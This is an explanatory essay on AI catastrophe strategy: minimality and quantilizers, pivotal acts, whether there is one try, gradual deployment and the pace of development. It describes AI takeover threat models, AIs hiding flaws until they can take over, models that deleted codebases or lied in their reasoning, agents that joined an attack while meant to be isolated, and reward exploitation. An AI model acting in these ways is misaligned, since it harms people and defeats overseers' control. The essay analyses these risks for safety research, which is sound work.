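The learner's caution also rules out good surprises, because it treats every unfamiliar event as a possible disaster. The guarantee that keeps the learner from causing new catastrophes can also keep it from achieving anything beyond the reach of all its mentors. Ebtekar and Cohen suggest using more capable or adventurous mentors, but someone would first have to show that those mentors were safe.

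## Should the first very powerful AI do as little as possible?

A learner that treats everything new as dangerous is safe partly because it does so little. But some researchers think the first very powerful AI would have to do at least one big thing. One of them is Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI. He expects that soon after one group builds such a system, others will too, and that one of their systems will destroy humanity unless something prevents it.

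In *Minimality principle*, an article on the reference website Arbital, Yudkowsky argues that the first very powerful AI should carry out the least dangerous plan that stops later systems from destroying the world, because each small increase in an AI's power makes it slightly more dangerous. An AI that did nothing would not satisfy this principle, because the later systems would still be a threat.

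### Dangerous kinds of thinking

On this view, the danger of a plan depends on the thinking an AI must do to carry it out, not on how drastic its actions look. Levelling a mountain with known machinery does more visible damage than inventing a new kind of microscopic machine, but the thinking needed for the invention may be much more dangerous.

If a dangerous kind of thinking is sometimes necessary, the AI should do it as few times as possible. Arbital gives the example of searching every field of knowledge for ways to reach a goal. An AI looking for a cheaper battery could search only within chemistry. If it searched every field, it might find that the easiest way to lower the price was to manipulate a government. Routine searches should stay within one field, while searches across all fields should be rare and visible to the programmers, who would approve each one in advance and check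 its results.

Suppose an AI makes 10,000 narrow searches with a risk of one in a billion each, and ten broad searches with a risk of one in 10,000 each. The narrow searches add 0.00001 to the total risk and the broad ones add 0.001. Cancelling five broad searches nearly halves the total, while cancelling 5,000 narrow ones hardly changes it.

That calculation treats each search as an independent risk. If the danger comes from a hidden flaw in the AI's goals, making fewer broad searches could do little to reduce the risk unless the AI made none.

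Bensinger (2023), in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, explains why thinking might be dangerous in itself. If someone picked a plan at random from all the plans that would achieve some extremely difficult goal, such as running a fast simulation of a whole human brain, Bensinger thinks that carrying it out would very probably kill everyone. He argues that the difficulty of the goal makes the plan dangerous, even if nobody involved wishes anyone harm. Achieving such a goal usually takes knowledge and technology that could do great harm. A plan is also more likely to succeed if it gathers resources and removes possible threats, and people use resources and might interfere.

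Nobody has sampled such plans, so this is a conjecture about what most of them are like. The argument also depends on how closely an AI's plans resemble random ones. Bensinger thinks current methods produce systems whose plans are closer to random ones than to those of brilliant humans. He adds that a system trained to imitate people need not think like a person, just as a program that models clouds need not be a cloud. But if designers could make an AI choose from plans that people might make, the argument would be much weaker.

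### Limited tasks and limited effort

A *task-directed* AI does limited jobs, such as making a vaccine for one virus, instead of pursuing an open-ended goal such as ending disease. It is one of two kinds of design that Arbital lists as following from the principle.

Giving an AI a limited job doesn't necessarily limit how hard it will try. An AI told to make 1,000 doses could make them and then keep looking for ways to be more certain it had succeeded, such as taking control of the factory from anyone who might interfere. Supporters of the principle therefore also want *mild optimisation*, in which the AI doesn't search as hard as it can for the best possible result.

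The simplest version is to accept any plan that is good enough, but that might include building a second AI that pursues the goal without restraint. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed a more precise design, the *quantilizer*, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises.

### How a quantilizer limits risk

The designers choose a distribution of ordinary actions, for example by estimating how likely a person is to take each one. The quantilizer ranks these actions by how well they seem to serve its goal and picks one at random from the best fraction q, so a 0.1-quantilizer picks from the best 10%.

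Suppose a person would be equally likely to choose any of 1,000 plans. One of them would cause a catastrophe, and a mistake in the AI's goal gives that plan the highest score.

| Who chooses | Plans considered | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| A person | All 1,000 | 0.1% |
| A 0.1-quantilizer | The best 100 | 1% |
| A 0.01-quantilizer | The best 10 | 10% |
| An AI that always takes the best-scoring plan | The best one | 100% |

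This is the worst case, because if the catastrophic plan had scored badly, the quantilizers would never have chosen it and would have been safer than the person.

In general, the quantilizer keeps a fraction q of the ordinary probability and scales it up to 100%, so no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. The expected harm therefore grows by at most the same factor:

expected harm ≤ ordinary expected harm / q

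If ordinary behaviour carries a risk of catastrophe p₀ each time, a quantilizer's risk per action is at most p₀/q. By Boole's inequality, its total risk over n uses is at most

n × p₀ / q

With an ordinary risk of one in a million, the limits are:

| Fraction (q) | 1 use | 100 uses | 10,000 uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.001% | 0.1% | 10% |
| 0.01 | 0.01% | 1% | No guarantee |
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 10% | No guarantee |

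Choosing ten times more selectively uses up as much of a risk budget as acting ten times as often.

*Explained simply quantilizers* describes Taylor's theorem that, if designers know nothing about the true harms except that ordinary behaviour has a limited expected harm, they can't do better than a quantilizer. If the AI made any action more than 1/q times as likely as usual, that action might be the only harmful one, and the expected harm could then exceed 1/q times the limit for ordinary behaviour. Within this cap, the AI does best by making the highest-scoring actions exactly 1/q times as likely as usual until the probabilities add up to 100%, which is what a quantilizer does.

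A simpler method is to draw N ordinary actions and take the best one. The chance that a particular bad action is among the N is at most N times its ordinary probability, so this method has the same upper bound as a quantilizer with q = 1/N. The computation it needs also grows with N.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee is only as reliable as the estimate of ordinary risk, and *Embedded Agency* (2019) asks where designers would find a distribution they could trust. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* considers asking a language model trained on human writing what a good person would do, but the model might imitate someone who merely thinks they are good. The harder the quantilizer selects for brilliance, the more likely it is to pick something no person would have written, such as the work of a deceptive AI posing as a great biologist.

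The guarantee also weakens as the task gets harder. Suppose ordinary attempts succeed with probability s and cause a catastrophe with probability p₀, and every success ranks above every failure. To be sure of success, the quantilizer must choose from the best fraction s of attempts, so its risk of catastrophe is at most p₀/s. If people succeed once in 1,000 attempts and cause a catastrophe once in a million, the limit is 0.1%. If they succeed only once in a billion attempts, the formula gives 1,000, which sets no limit because a probability can't exceed 1. So a quantilizer helps with tasks that people are much more likely to accomplish than to turn into catastrophes, which probably excludes preventing every other group in the world from building a dangerous AI.

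Repeated use causes a further difficulty because the limit of n × p₀/q assumes that ordinary behaviour would be equally safe in every situation the AI reaches, and the AI's own choices can lead it into more dangerous ones. Suppose an assistant makes ten decisions, and at each one a person would have a 10% chance of taking more control of a computer network. Only taking more control all ten times causes a catastrophe, and a person would have a 1 in 10 billion chance of doing that. But if more control always scores best, a 0.1-quantilizer takes it every time, and catastrophe is certain. By the tenth decision, even a person choosing in its place would have a 10% chance of causing the catastrophe.

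The quantilizer could instead treat all ten decisions as one choice and pick from the best 10% of complete plans. Its risk would then be at most one in a billion, but it would gain much less from being selective. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games.

MIRI and *Embedded Agency* also differ on whether a quantilizer would stay restrained. MIRI suggests that it would avoid handing its decisions to an unrestrained AI, because that would be a bizarre thing for a person to do. *Embedded Agency* argues that a quantilizer has no special reason to keep the same design when it improves itself or builds a successor. MIRI's answer works only if the trusted distribution makes building an unrestrained successor very unlikely. That may not hold for a distribution drawn from the behaviour of AI developers, who now build more powerful systems as an ordinary part of their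 work.

Designers may also be tempted to lower q, because a lower q seems to improve the AI's results until the AI suddenly fails. One participant in a discussion on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, notes that nobody has settled how to train a quantilizer in practice.

### One decisive act or many smaller ones

Yudkowsky expects even the least dangerous plan to be a large one. A *pivotal act* is a single act big enough to move humanity off a dangerous path, and his example is an AI that destroys all the world's GPUs, the chips that run most advanced AI. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, an essay by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, quotes Yudkowsky's argument that no weaker act will work, because any AI powerful enough to stop everyone else from building a dangerous AI would itself be dangerous.

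Supporters define "pivotal act" strictly. *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* explains that people would otherwise call their favourite projects pivotal for adding something to a large pool of good things. A better tool for proving theorems might help safety research a little, but it wouldn't stop anyone from building a dangerous AI.

In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), Critch argues that an AI company shouldn't even plan to shut down its rivals by force. Such a company would need staff who were willing to sabotage other people's property, and those staff might also turn on one another. Rivals would hear of the plan from people who changed jobs, fear for their own safety and hurry to build a powerful AI first. Once the company had a powerful AI, it would be under pressure to use it before anyone could intervene, and might act rashly. Critch accepts that humanity may need ways to disable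 runaway AI, but doesn't want AI companies to be the ones planning to build them.

Critch would rather reach the same result through many acts by many institutions. For example, several states and companies could each help to secure the internet and install devices that disable computers running rogue AI. Critch thinks this would be safer and more practical than leaving everything to one company, but doesn't predict that it would succeed.

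Yudkowsky replied that the proposal sounds less frightening only because it is vague. Someone would have to monitor every computer in the world, deal with countries that refused and make sure that whoever ran the system stayed friendly. This is a strong objection to this example, because it might require as much coercion as destroying the chips. But it doesn't address Critch's point that planning a decisive act makes rivals more reckless long before anyone carries it out.

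One commenter on Critch's first essay points out that people who favour a pivotal act usually do so because they don't expect the United Nations or anyone else to step in, and adds that "humanity should do X" is not a plan. Critch thinks companies could get institutions to act by showing influential outsiders what their systems can already do.

Whether the first very powerful AI should do as little as possible depends largely on how dangerous it is to wait. Suppose one decisive act has a 5% risk of catastrophe and immediately removes the threat from other AI systems. The alternative is 100 smaller measures, each with a 0.01% risk of catastrophe, spread over ten years in which the other systems remain a threat.

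| Plan | Summed hazard | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive act | 0.051 | 5.0% |
| Smaller measures, other systems add 0.2% a year | 0.030 | 3.0% |
| Smaller measures, other systems add 1% a year | 0.110 | 10.4% |
| Decisive act, after two years of racing that add 3% a year | 0.111 | 10.5% |

The last row represents Critch's objection. If the plan frightens rivals into taking more risks, it can cause more deaths than it prevents, even if the act itself goes well. Nobody has measured any of these hazards, so people who disagree about them can reasonably reach opposite conclusions.

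### Small steps when a large one looks safer

Some people think the builders of the first powerful AI should take small steps even when a larger one looks less risky, because they distrust the builders' judgement. The builders might be tempted, for example, to start by asking the AI to make them vastly wiser, and might not think of everything that could go wrong.

Suppose the builders estimate that one large step has a 0.5% risk, while ten small steps have a 0.2% risk each, or about 2% in total. By these estimates, the large step is about four times safer. But if there is a 10% chance that they have misjudged the large step and its true risk is 20%, its average risk is 2.45%, which is worse than the small steps.

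This works only if the builders judge small steps more reliably than large ones. If there is also a 10% chance that they have misjudged the small steps and each really carries a 1% risk, the average total risk of the small steps rises to 2.7%, and the large step is safer again.

Always choosing the smallest step would also make the estimated risks nearly irrelevant, since they would matter only when steps tied for smallest, which would rarely happen. A better rule is to set a maximum size and choose the least risky useful step below it.

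Small steps are most useful when people can learn from each one before taking the next. NASA hopes to do this with the test flight it added before its Moon landing. No comparable trial has shown whether dividing a powerful AI's work into smaller steps makes it safer.

### Is there only one try?

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that some steps can't be tested in advance. According to Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics*, they believe nobody knows how to make a superintelligent AI share human interests.

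A discussion of *A non review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes the book as dividing AI development into two periods. In the first, an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist having its goals changed. In the second, it must never try to kill everyone, because it would succeed. Researchers can run tests only in the first period, but the results have to hold in the second.

The book's online supplement compares this with making a colleague, Bob, the mock dictator of a town to see whether he could be trusted to rule a country. Bob knows that the townspeople are watching and could still beat him up, so his good behaviour is weak evidence of what he would do with an army. Similarly, an AI that can't take over has less reason to reveal that it would like to.

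Yudkowsky adds examples from engineering in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*. NASA's Viking 1 lander could receive new software by radio, so engineers could correct mistakes after launch. In 1982, an update meant to protect the battery accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and the lander never received another message. The Mars Observer probe disappeared three days before it was due to enter orbit, probably because leaked fuel vapours had built up over eleven months in space and then exploded. NASA knew the relevant physics and had flown earlier probes, but no test on Earth had fully reproduced those eleven months.

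Engineers could correct many of the mistakes in these projects, but each project also had one mistake they could not correct. Yudkowsky therefore rejects the reply that AI will advance gradually. Germany invaded France in 1940 one battalion after another, and France still had no time to extend its fortifications once it saw where the Germans were coming through.

The examples show that careful testing can fail to predict what happens in real use, but not how often it fails. Viking 1 had worked on Mars for six years when the fatal update arrived. Yudkowsky argues that AI is much harder, because engineers understand spacecraft far better than anyone understands the inside of an AI, and because superintelligence would differ more from today's systems than space differs from a test chamber. The essay doesn't settle how much people can learn before the first critical try, and a commenter replies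 that this is what the dispute is about, since everyone accepts that there is such a try.

### Learning from gradual deployment

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, thinks people can learn a great deal from weaker models. In the same 2025 discussion, he describes a long series of models, each slightly more capable than the last, that do the work of an intern, then a junior employee, then a manager. People use each one in the real world before building much stronger ones. A tendency to deceive or pursue forbidden goals would probably change gradually too, so people would see increasingly large failures well before one could kill everyone.

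Barak argues that a model would give no warning only if it developed secret goals, cared about nothing except taking over and waited for a later model to act. It would also have to hide this perfectly while still making mistakes at other tasks. Barak accepts that people might ignore the warnings and "still end up in a very bad place", but in that case humanity would have had many tries and wasted them all.

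Critics answer that AIs able to take over would be too intelligent to give themselves away early. Researchers could catch and correct several deceptive models and still not know whether their methods would catch the first one able to take over. If the methods failed on that model, researchers could not try again.

Suppose a dangerous flaw persists through ten generations of AI that are too weak to cause a catastrophe, and each generation has an independent 20% chance of revealing it. The chance of at least one warning is 89%. If the AIs hide the flaw so well that each generation has only a 1% chance of revealing it, the chance of a warning falls to 9.6%. Adding more generations helps much less if they all hide the flaw for the same reason.

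Making AI more cautious could further reduce the number of warnings. Some researchers want to train AIs to be risk-averse, so that they would prefer a small, certain reward to a gamble on seizing power. A reader of Forethought's newsletter asked whether such AIs would rebel only when nobody could stop them. The reply was that an AI could accept payment for evidence that it or another AI had the wrong goals, which would warn people without doing damage.

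Recent failures support part of Barak's prediction. Participants in the 2025 discussion mention AIs that had deleted whole codebases or lied in their written reasoning, and in July 2026 hundreds of AI agents joined an attack on Hugging Face. People could see these failures and were still able to respond. But several participants complain that developers fix each problem separately without fixing the underlying cause. One wants nobody to build stronger models until current ones almost never fail the safety tests they are capable of passing. Another warns that researchers can mistake a falling failure rate for real progress.

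There is less evidence on whether lessons carry over to stronger systems. One of Barak's critics points out that models often behave well when trained lightly towards some measure of success, but start exploiting flaws in that measure when trained harder. Barak agrees that things can get worse with scale, but expects people to notice if they keep measuring. Measuring has worked for failures that AIs don't hide. Researchers could learn more by fixing a problem in one generation of models and checking whether the same method works in the next. This would be better evidence than a low failure rate in a single model, although it couldn't test an AI that knew it could take over.

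### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea that a single failure of AI need be catastrophic. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world but took decades to spread because people and organisations had to adapt. They expect companies to trust an AI with important decisions only after it has proved reliable in less important ones, so an AI that followed instructions in absurdly literal ways would fail long before anyone put it in charge of anything vital.

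They also think that safety depends on more than the AI's goals. People can limit what a system can access, monitor it and prepare to recover from its mistakes. If this makes failures survivable, people can learn by trial and error. A pivotal act would then be a terrible idea, because it would mean taking an enormous risk to prevent a catastrophe that ordinary precautions could prevent.

Yudkowsky and Soares would reply, using the example of Bob, that a good record in minor roles may not show what an AI would do once nobody could remove it. The safeguards might also fail together, or a capable enough AI might disable them. Barak, who takes a middle position, expects gradual progress but accepts that if many AIs were deeply embedded in the world's infrastructure and all turned malicious at once, they might be able to cause human extinction.

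The 2026 analysis of agents attempting long tasks found that current AI systems make mistakes that can't be undone. But an irreversible action, such as permanently deleting a file, is usually far from a catastrophe, and society has so far survived every AI failure. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect that, but so would Yudkowsky and Soares, who think today's systems are still too weak to kill everyone.

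A reviewer in Lawfare concludes that the book's main claim remains unproven and depends on how hard it is to give AI the right goals, whether an AI with the wrong ones could defeat humanity, and what happens before anyone builds the first superhuman system. The minimality principle depends on similar questions. If later systems could destroy humanity and ordinary institutions couldn't stop them in time, an AI that did only what was needed to stop them might be worth a considerable risk. If institutions could stop them, the least dangerous plan might not require a very powerful AI.

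## Does slowing a dangerous technology lower the total risk?

The minimality principle limits what the first very powerful AI does. Another proposal is to develop such systems more slowly, so that researchers and governments have more time to prepare. Slowing down can lower the total risk, but it can also raise it, because people spend more time exposed to systems that are already dangerous.

### State risk and step risk

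Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes two sources of danger. *State risk* comes from having a dangerous technology in use, and it builds up every month. *Step risk*, which some economists call transition risk, comes from moving to a stronger technology whose properties nobody yet knows. Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) applies the distinction to AI companies. A company that pauses development avoids step risk during the pause, but its existing models still carry state risk.

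The summed hazard is

H = h₁t₁ + h₂t₂ + … + k₁ + k₂ + …

where h₁ is the yearly hazard of having the first system in use, t₁ is the number of years before the next system replaces it, and k₁ is the hazard of making that replacement. The pace of development affects only the times. Slowing down by itself therefore adds state risk and leaves step risk unchanged.

Suppose developers will replace today's AI with four stronger systems, one after another, and the last one will be safe. Until then, whichever system is in use has a state hazard of 2% a year. Each of the four steps also carries a risk, which is either 1% at any speed, or 1% at a pace of one step a year and rises in proportion to speed.

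| Time with each system | State hazard | Total risk, fixed step risk | Total risk, step risk rising with speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.02 | 5.8% | 16.5% |
| 6 months | 0.04 | 7.7% | 11.3% |
| 1 year | 0.08 | 11.3% | 11.3% |
| 2 years | 0.16 | 18.1% | 16.5% |

If the risk of each step is fixed, going faster is always safer, but if that risk rises with speed, the safest pace is about eight and a half months per system. A reactor valve has a best interval between tests for the same reason.

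Slowing down can also lower the total risk if people use the extra time for safety work. If the risk per step stays fixed, spending two years on each system instead of one raises the summed hazard from 0.12 to 0.20. The slower plan is safer only if the extra safety work cuts both the risk per step and the risk per year by more than 40%.

### The case for faster growth

The example assumes that the last system is safe. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue that anyone who hopes for a very long future has to assume something similar. If the yearly risk of catastrophe never falls towards zero, a catastrophe is certain eventually. If it falls fast enough, humanity is in a temporary "time of perils", and faster progress ends that period sooner.

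In their first model, the hazard depends only on the level of technology. Faster progress means less time at each level, so it lowers the total risk unless catastrophe was certain anyway. Permanent stagnation is the worst choice because the present hazard then continues forever. Returning to the technology of 1924 might lower the hazard for a while, but people would have to live through the past century's nuclear standoffs again.

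The gain from a modest acceleration is small. In one of the paper's examples, the chance of surviving indefinitely is about 65%, and the current hazard is 0.1% a year and rising by 2% a year. Skipping ten years of development lowers the summed hazard by about 0.011 and raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points.

Growth may also make people more willing to pay for safety. As a society gets richer, people value survival more relative to extra consumption. Even if every new technology is more dangerous than the last, the hazard can therefore rise at first, then fall once people sacrifice enough consumption to control it. Faster growth makes that decline start sooner.

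Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in a later version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and may be high. A passage from the paper, quoted in 2PM's business blog post *Strategy* (2026), allows for step risk rising steeply with speed. In that case growth can be too fast for safety, but the safest rate is still above zero if there is any state risk.

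This conclusion depends on looking far enough ahead. In the example with four steps, keeping today's AI forever adds 0.02 of hazard a year. For the first six years, this is safer than taking one step a year, but afterwards it is more dangerous. Someone who cared only about the next five years would therefore prefer to stop at today's AI.

### When faster growth raises the risk

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also describe cases in which acceleration is harmful. Suppose step hazard per year is proportional to v^ζ, where v is the speed of progress. Covering a given stretch of technology takes a time proportional to 1/v, so the step risk for the whole stretch is proportional to

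v^(ζ − 1)

If ζ is 1, speed doesn't affect the total risk. If ζ is 2, doubling the speed doubles the risk. If ζ is one half, doubling the speed cuts the risk by 29%.

Good policy can raise the threshold above which acceleration becomes harmful. Once a society is giving up consumption for safety, a brief acceleration lowers step risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1). β measures how strongly giving up consumption reduces the hazard, and γ (which must be above 1) measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If both are 2, the threshold is 3. This result assumes that one safety measure can cover many experiments at once, which is reasonable for monitoring wastewater for new diseases but not for protective equipment that every laboratory must buy.

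Acceleration can also be harmful if safety doesn't keep up. In another of their examples, the hazard is the level of technology multiplied by a safety factor that falls as 1/(1 + t)², where t is time, however fast technology advances. If technology grows as (1 + t)^k, the summed hazard is 1/(1 − k) for k below 1 and infinite otherwise:

| Growth of technology (k) | Summed hazard | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
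| 0 (none) | 1 | 63% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 86% |
| 0.75 | 4 | 98% |
| 1 or more | Infinite | 100% |

AI would resemble this example if safety research took the same number of years no matter how fast companies built stronger AI systems. It would be closer to the first model if stronger systems sped up safety research equally.

The argument for growth is weak evidence about slowing AI alone, because it covers speeding up all technologies together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that speeding up vaccines while holding back the engineering of pathogens may be safer than changing the pace of everything. They also assume that governments balance safety against consumption sensibly, but cite Shulman and Thornley's argument that real policy falls far short of this.

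### How much risk growth can justify

A planner might accept extra risk in return for greater wealth. The economist Charles Jones studied this choice in 2024, using a model in which AI speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction, and the planner decides how long to run it. Bostrom (2026) notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that the best length of time depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer.

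A simple calculation shows why. Suppose AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction. Running it for one more year adds a tenth of a year's consumption to every future year, at a 1% risk of losing all those years. If people value a year of life as much as v years' worth of consumption, continuing is worthwhile as long as

0.01 × v < 0.1

So the planner should stop when v reaches 10. This is the burglar's rule again, because v rises as people get richer and have more to lose.

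Suppose v is 6 today. The result depends on how much less a dollar is worth to someone who is twice as rich:

| Value of a dollar when wealth doubles | Years before stopping | Rise in consumption | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls to a half | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| Falls to a quarter | 4.5 | 57% | 4.4% |

In the second case, even infinite wealth would make life only one-sixth better than it is now, so it could justify a one-off risk of at most 14%. The first case has no such limit. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, similarly find that a planner may prefer to do without *transformative AI* (AI that can do all economically valuable work better than people) if nobody can reduce its extinction risk to zero. They say that only unbounded benefits from consumption can overturn this result.

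AI might also lengthen people's lives. Jones found that this greatly increases the risk a planner should tolerate, since extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does.

### Risky surgery or Russian roulette?

Bostrom argues that developing superintelligence is more like having risky surgery for a fatal disease than playing Russian roulette. Someone who refuses to play roulette is safe, but everyone alive today will eventually die without better medicine, and about 170,000 people die every day.

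The simplest version of the argument compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Suppose people have 40 years left on average, and a successful launch would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy as long as

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below 97%. If success would add only 20 years, the limit falls to 33%.

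That doesn't mean people should launch at a risk of 97%, because waiting may be better than either option. Bostrom's formula for the best waiting time implies that people should launch once the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the present yearly death rate of 1/40, m₁ is the later rate of 1/1,400, and r is the rate at which safety work lowers the risk (about 0.105 for a fall of 10% a year). Roughly, people should wait as long as the risk of the launch is falling faster than they are dying. If the initial risk is 50%, this gives:

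| Yearly fall in risk | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | None | 50% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.0% |

Waiting achieves too little to justify the deaths that occur in the meantime if safety work is very slow, and only a short wait is needed if it is very fast.

Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest just after researchers have a system capable of superintelligence, because they can then test the system itself and use it to help with the research. He therefore advises developing the capability quickly, then pausing for a few months or years before full deployment, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The length of the pause should depend on what the tests find.

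These calculations count only people now alive, which is their most important limitation. Bostrom chooses this view deliberately and leaves the interests of future generations to later work. Including them could change the answer greatly. Suppose the only downside of waiting were a 0.01% yearly chance that something else ended civilisation. If the initial risk were 50% and fell by 10% a year, the best wait would rise from 9.4 years to about 60, and the risk at launch would fall to about 0.1%. Bostrom argued in a 2003 paper that counting future generations can justify even very long delays if they make extinction less likely.

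Even people now alive would disagree about the right date, because the old and the sick have more reason to hurry than the young and healthy. Most people would refuse a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them at once. Bostrom finds that accounting for this caution lengthens the best wait, though not dramatically.

The advice to move quickly and pause late also assumes that developers can safely keep a very powerful system while they study it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in a test that was supposed to isolate them. A late pause may therefore carry a high state risk.

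Pauses can also go wrong in practice. Bostrom warns that development might move to less careful countries or secret military programmes, or that a temporary pause might become permanent. If chips and algorithms kept improving during a pause, AI might advance explosively once the pause ended. A leading company avoids many of these problems if it uses up its own lead to take extra precautions, but such leads currently last only a few months.

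### A cap of 1% a month

In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposes that independent assessors with access to each AI company estimate its risk of causing an existential catastrophe. The government would then enforce a cap on that risk, for example 1% per company per month.

If the companies' risks are independent, a cap of 1% a month allows:

| Companies, each at 1% a month | One year | Two years |
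|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 21% |
| 3 | 30% | 52% |
| 4 | 38% | 62% |

If all four companies shared a flaw that would make them fail together, the risk over a year would be only 11%. Regulators couldn't count on that, and each new company with its own allowance could add to the total risk.

The 1% figure comes from an example and is not a judgement that this risk is acceptable. The AI Futures Project supposes that at full speed it would take 18 months to get from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly all mental work. It puts the risk of an irreversible AI takeover during that period at 75%, and supposes that a cap could reduce this to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. With three companies, that is an average risk of about 1% per company per month. The cap itself would be higher than this average, because some months would be more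 dangerous than others.

These numbers are consistent only if the period stays short. Three companies that each run a 1% risk of catastrophe a month reach a combined risk of 40% after 17 months. If regulation extended development to 30 months, the combined risk would be almost 60%, and each company would have to average 0.57% a month to keep it at 40%.

The AI Futures Project acknowledges that a 1% risk is enormous by aviation standards. It equals about 1 in 73,000 per hour, roughly 14,000 times the limit for a single catastrophic failure condition in an aircraft. But the group thinks even 1% might be extremely hard to achieve while AI is changing so quickly.

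Nobody could check the estimates against experience in time. By the rule of three, showing that the risk was below 1% a month would take about 300 company-months without a catastrophe, which is 25 years for one company, and the models would change completely in that time. Assessors would therefore have to rely on their judgement, and the AI Futures Project expects companies to press them for low estimates. It adds that monthly assessments may give companies too little reason to do long-term safety research.

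Simpler rules would be easier to enforce. The government could require companies to use at least 70% of their computing power to serve customers and 25% for published safety research, or bar them from using models less than nine months old for AI research. But a fixed limit on research computing would add most of the extra time while AI is still relatively weak. The AI Futures Project would rather have that time later, when the danger is greater and AI can help more with safety.

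### Can a cap and a deadline both hold?

If one country slows down, another may overtake it. The AI Futures Project estimates that China is four to eight months behind the United States and would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. Gan therefore asks whether a regulator can promise both a monthly ceiling on the hazard and a delay of no more than a year at any stage of development.

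In this model, safety research builds up knowledge, S, which reduces every later hazard:

hazard = (state hazard + step hazard) × e^(−S)

In the AI Futures Project's example, development at full speed takes 18 months and carries a 75% total risk. Three-quarters of the summed hazard falls in the last three months. The ceiling on risk is about 4.9% a month for three companies together, or 1.6% each.

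Without any safety research, the state hazard of the final model would be 57 times the ceiling, so researchers would have to halve it about 5.8 times. Using all of a company's computing power, they would need 2.9 months for each halving, or about 17 months in total. Development may last at most 30 months, so if safety research were less than 57% as productive as this, no policy could meet both the hazard ceiling and the time limit.

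A policy of learning first and developing later can work. The company spends a year using all its computing power for safety research. Its computing power quadruples during that year, so it can then follow the full-speed development path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half. It uses the rest for more safety research and finishes exactly a year later than it would have at full speed.

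Both promises hold under this policy if safety research is at least 69% as productive as Gan assumes. At 69%, the total risk is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. If the research is as productive as Gan assumes, the risk is 2%.

Customers would get nothing for 30 months, but they would lose only 13% of the value of the company's services over five years, because much larger computing resources become available later. If the regulator could be sure that safety research was as productive as assumed, the company could limit its learning period to seven and a half months. Customers would then lose 4.1% of the five-year value, and the total risk would be 8%.

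The fall from 75% to 8% illustrates how the policy could work, but it isn't a forecast. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe. Gan infers this from the AI Futures Project's guess that regulation could lower the total risk from 75% to 40%, treating that regulation as a one-year pause. Gan also assumes that companies obey, that regulators can measure the hazard, and that the danger ends once AI outperforms top experts.

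Another assumption is that lessons from weaker models fully protect people from stronger ones. Much of the disagreement between Barak and his critics is about whether this is true. If half of that knowledge lost its value as AI advanced, the learn-first policy would need safety research to be more productive than Gan assumes.

The same assumption affects when to pause. In a simpler version, the company pauses for a year, uses its research computing for safety work and then resumes the original path. If the knowledge lasts, the company should pause at the start, which lowers the risk to 15%. If half the knowledge loses its value and stronger models make safety research three times as productive, the best pause starts in the tenth month and leaves a risk of 27%, compared with 30% for a pause at the start. This supports Bostrom's reason for pausing late, but the benefit in this example is small.

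Gan also considers what happens if safety research achieves nothing. Limiting capability research enough to delay completion by a year then raises the total risk by 5.4 percentage points, as expected from the extra state risk. But a year's pause at the start lowers it by 4.7 points, because the early models are not very dangerous and the company's growing computing power lets it pass through the dangerous stages faster afterwards. That benefit could disappear if step risk rose more than in proportion to speed.

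### Speed limits when companies know more

A regulator may know less about a technology than the company developing it. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) study a company that learns both by expanding a technology and by waiting. The technology may be beneficial or harmful, and the company can't reverse an expansion. The company cares too little about harm to others, or gains too much from success.

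Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an *adaptive speed limit*. At each date, the regulator works out how far it would itself expand the technology, given what it knows, and forbids the company to go further. It updates the limit as it learns more. They prove that no other policy gives society a better result in the worst case, whatever the company privately knows and however biased it is.

Suppose the limit is a million users this year and five million next year. If the company privately discovers a danger and stops at 200,000, the regulator has no reason to object, because the company is more eager to expand than society is, and anything that makes it hesitate should worry society too. If the company privately discovers that the technology is safe, it still has to wait until the regulator learns more to exceed the limit, which is a drawback of the guarantee.

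The regulator would also have no reason to abandon the policy later. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, when there are finitely many possible levels of technology, the adaptive speed limit is the only policy with both this property and the worst-case guarantee.

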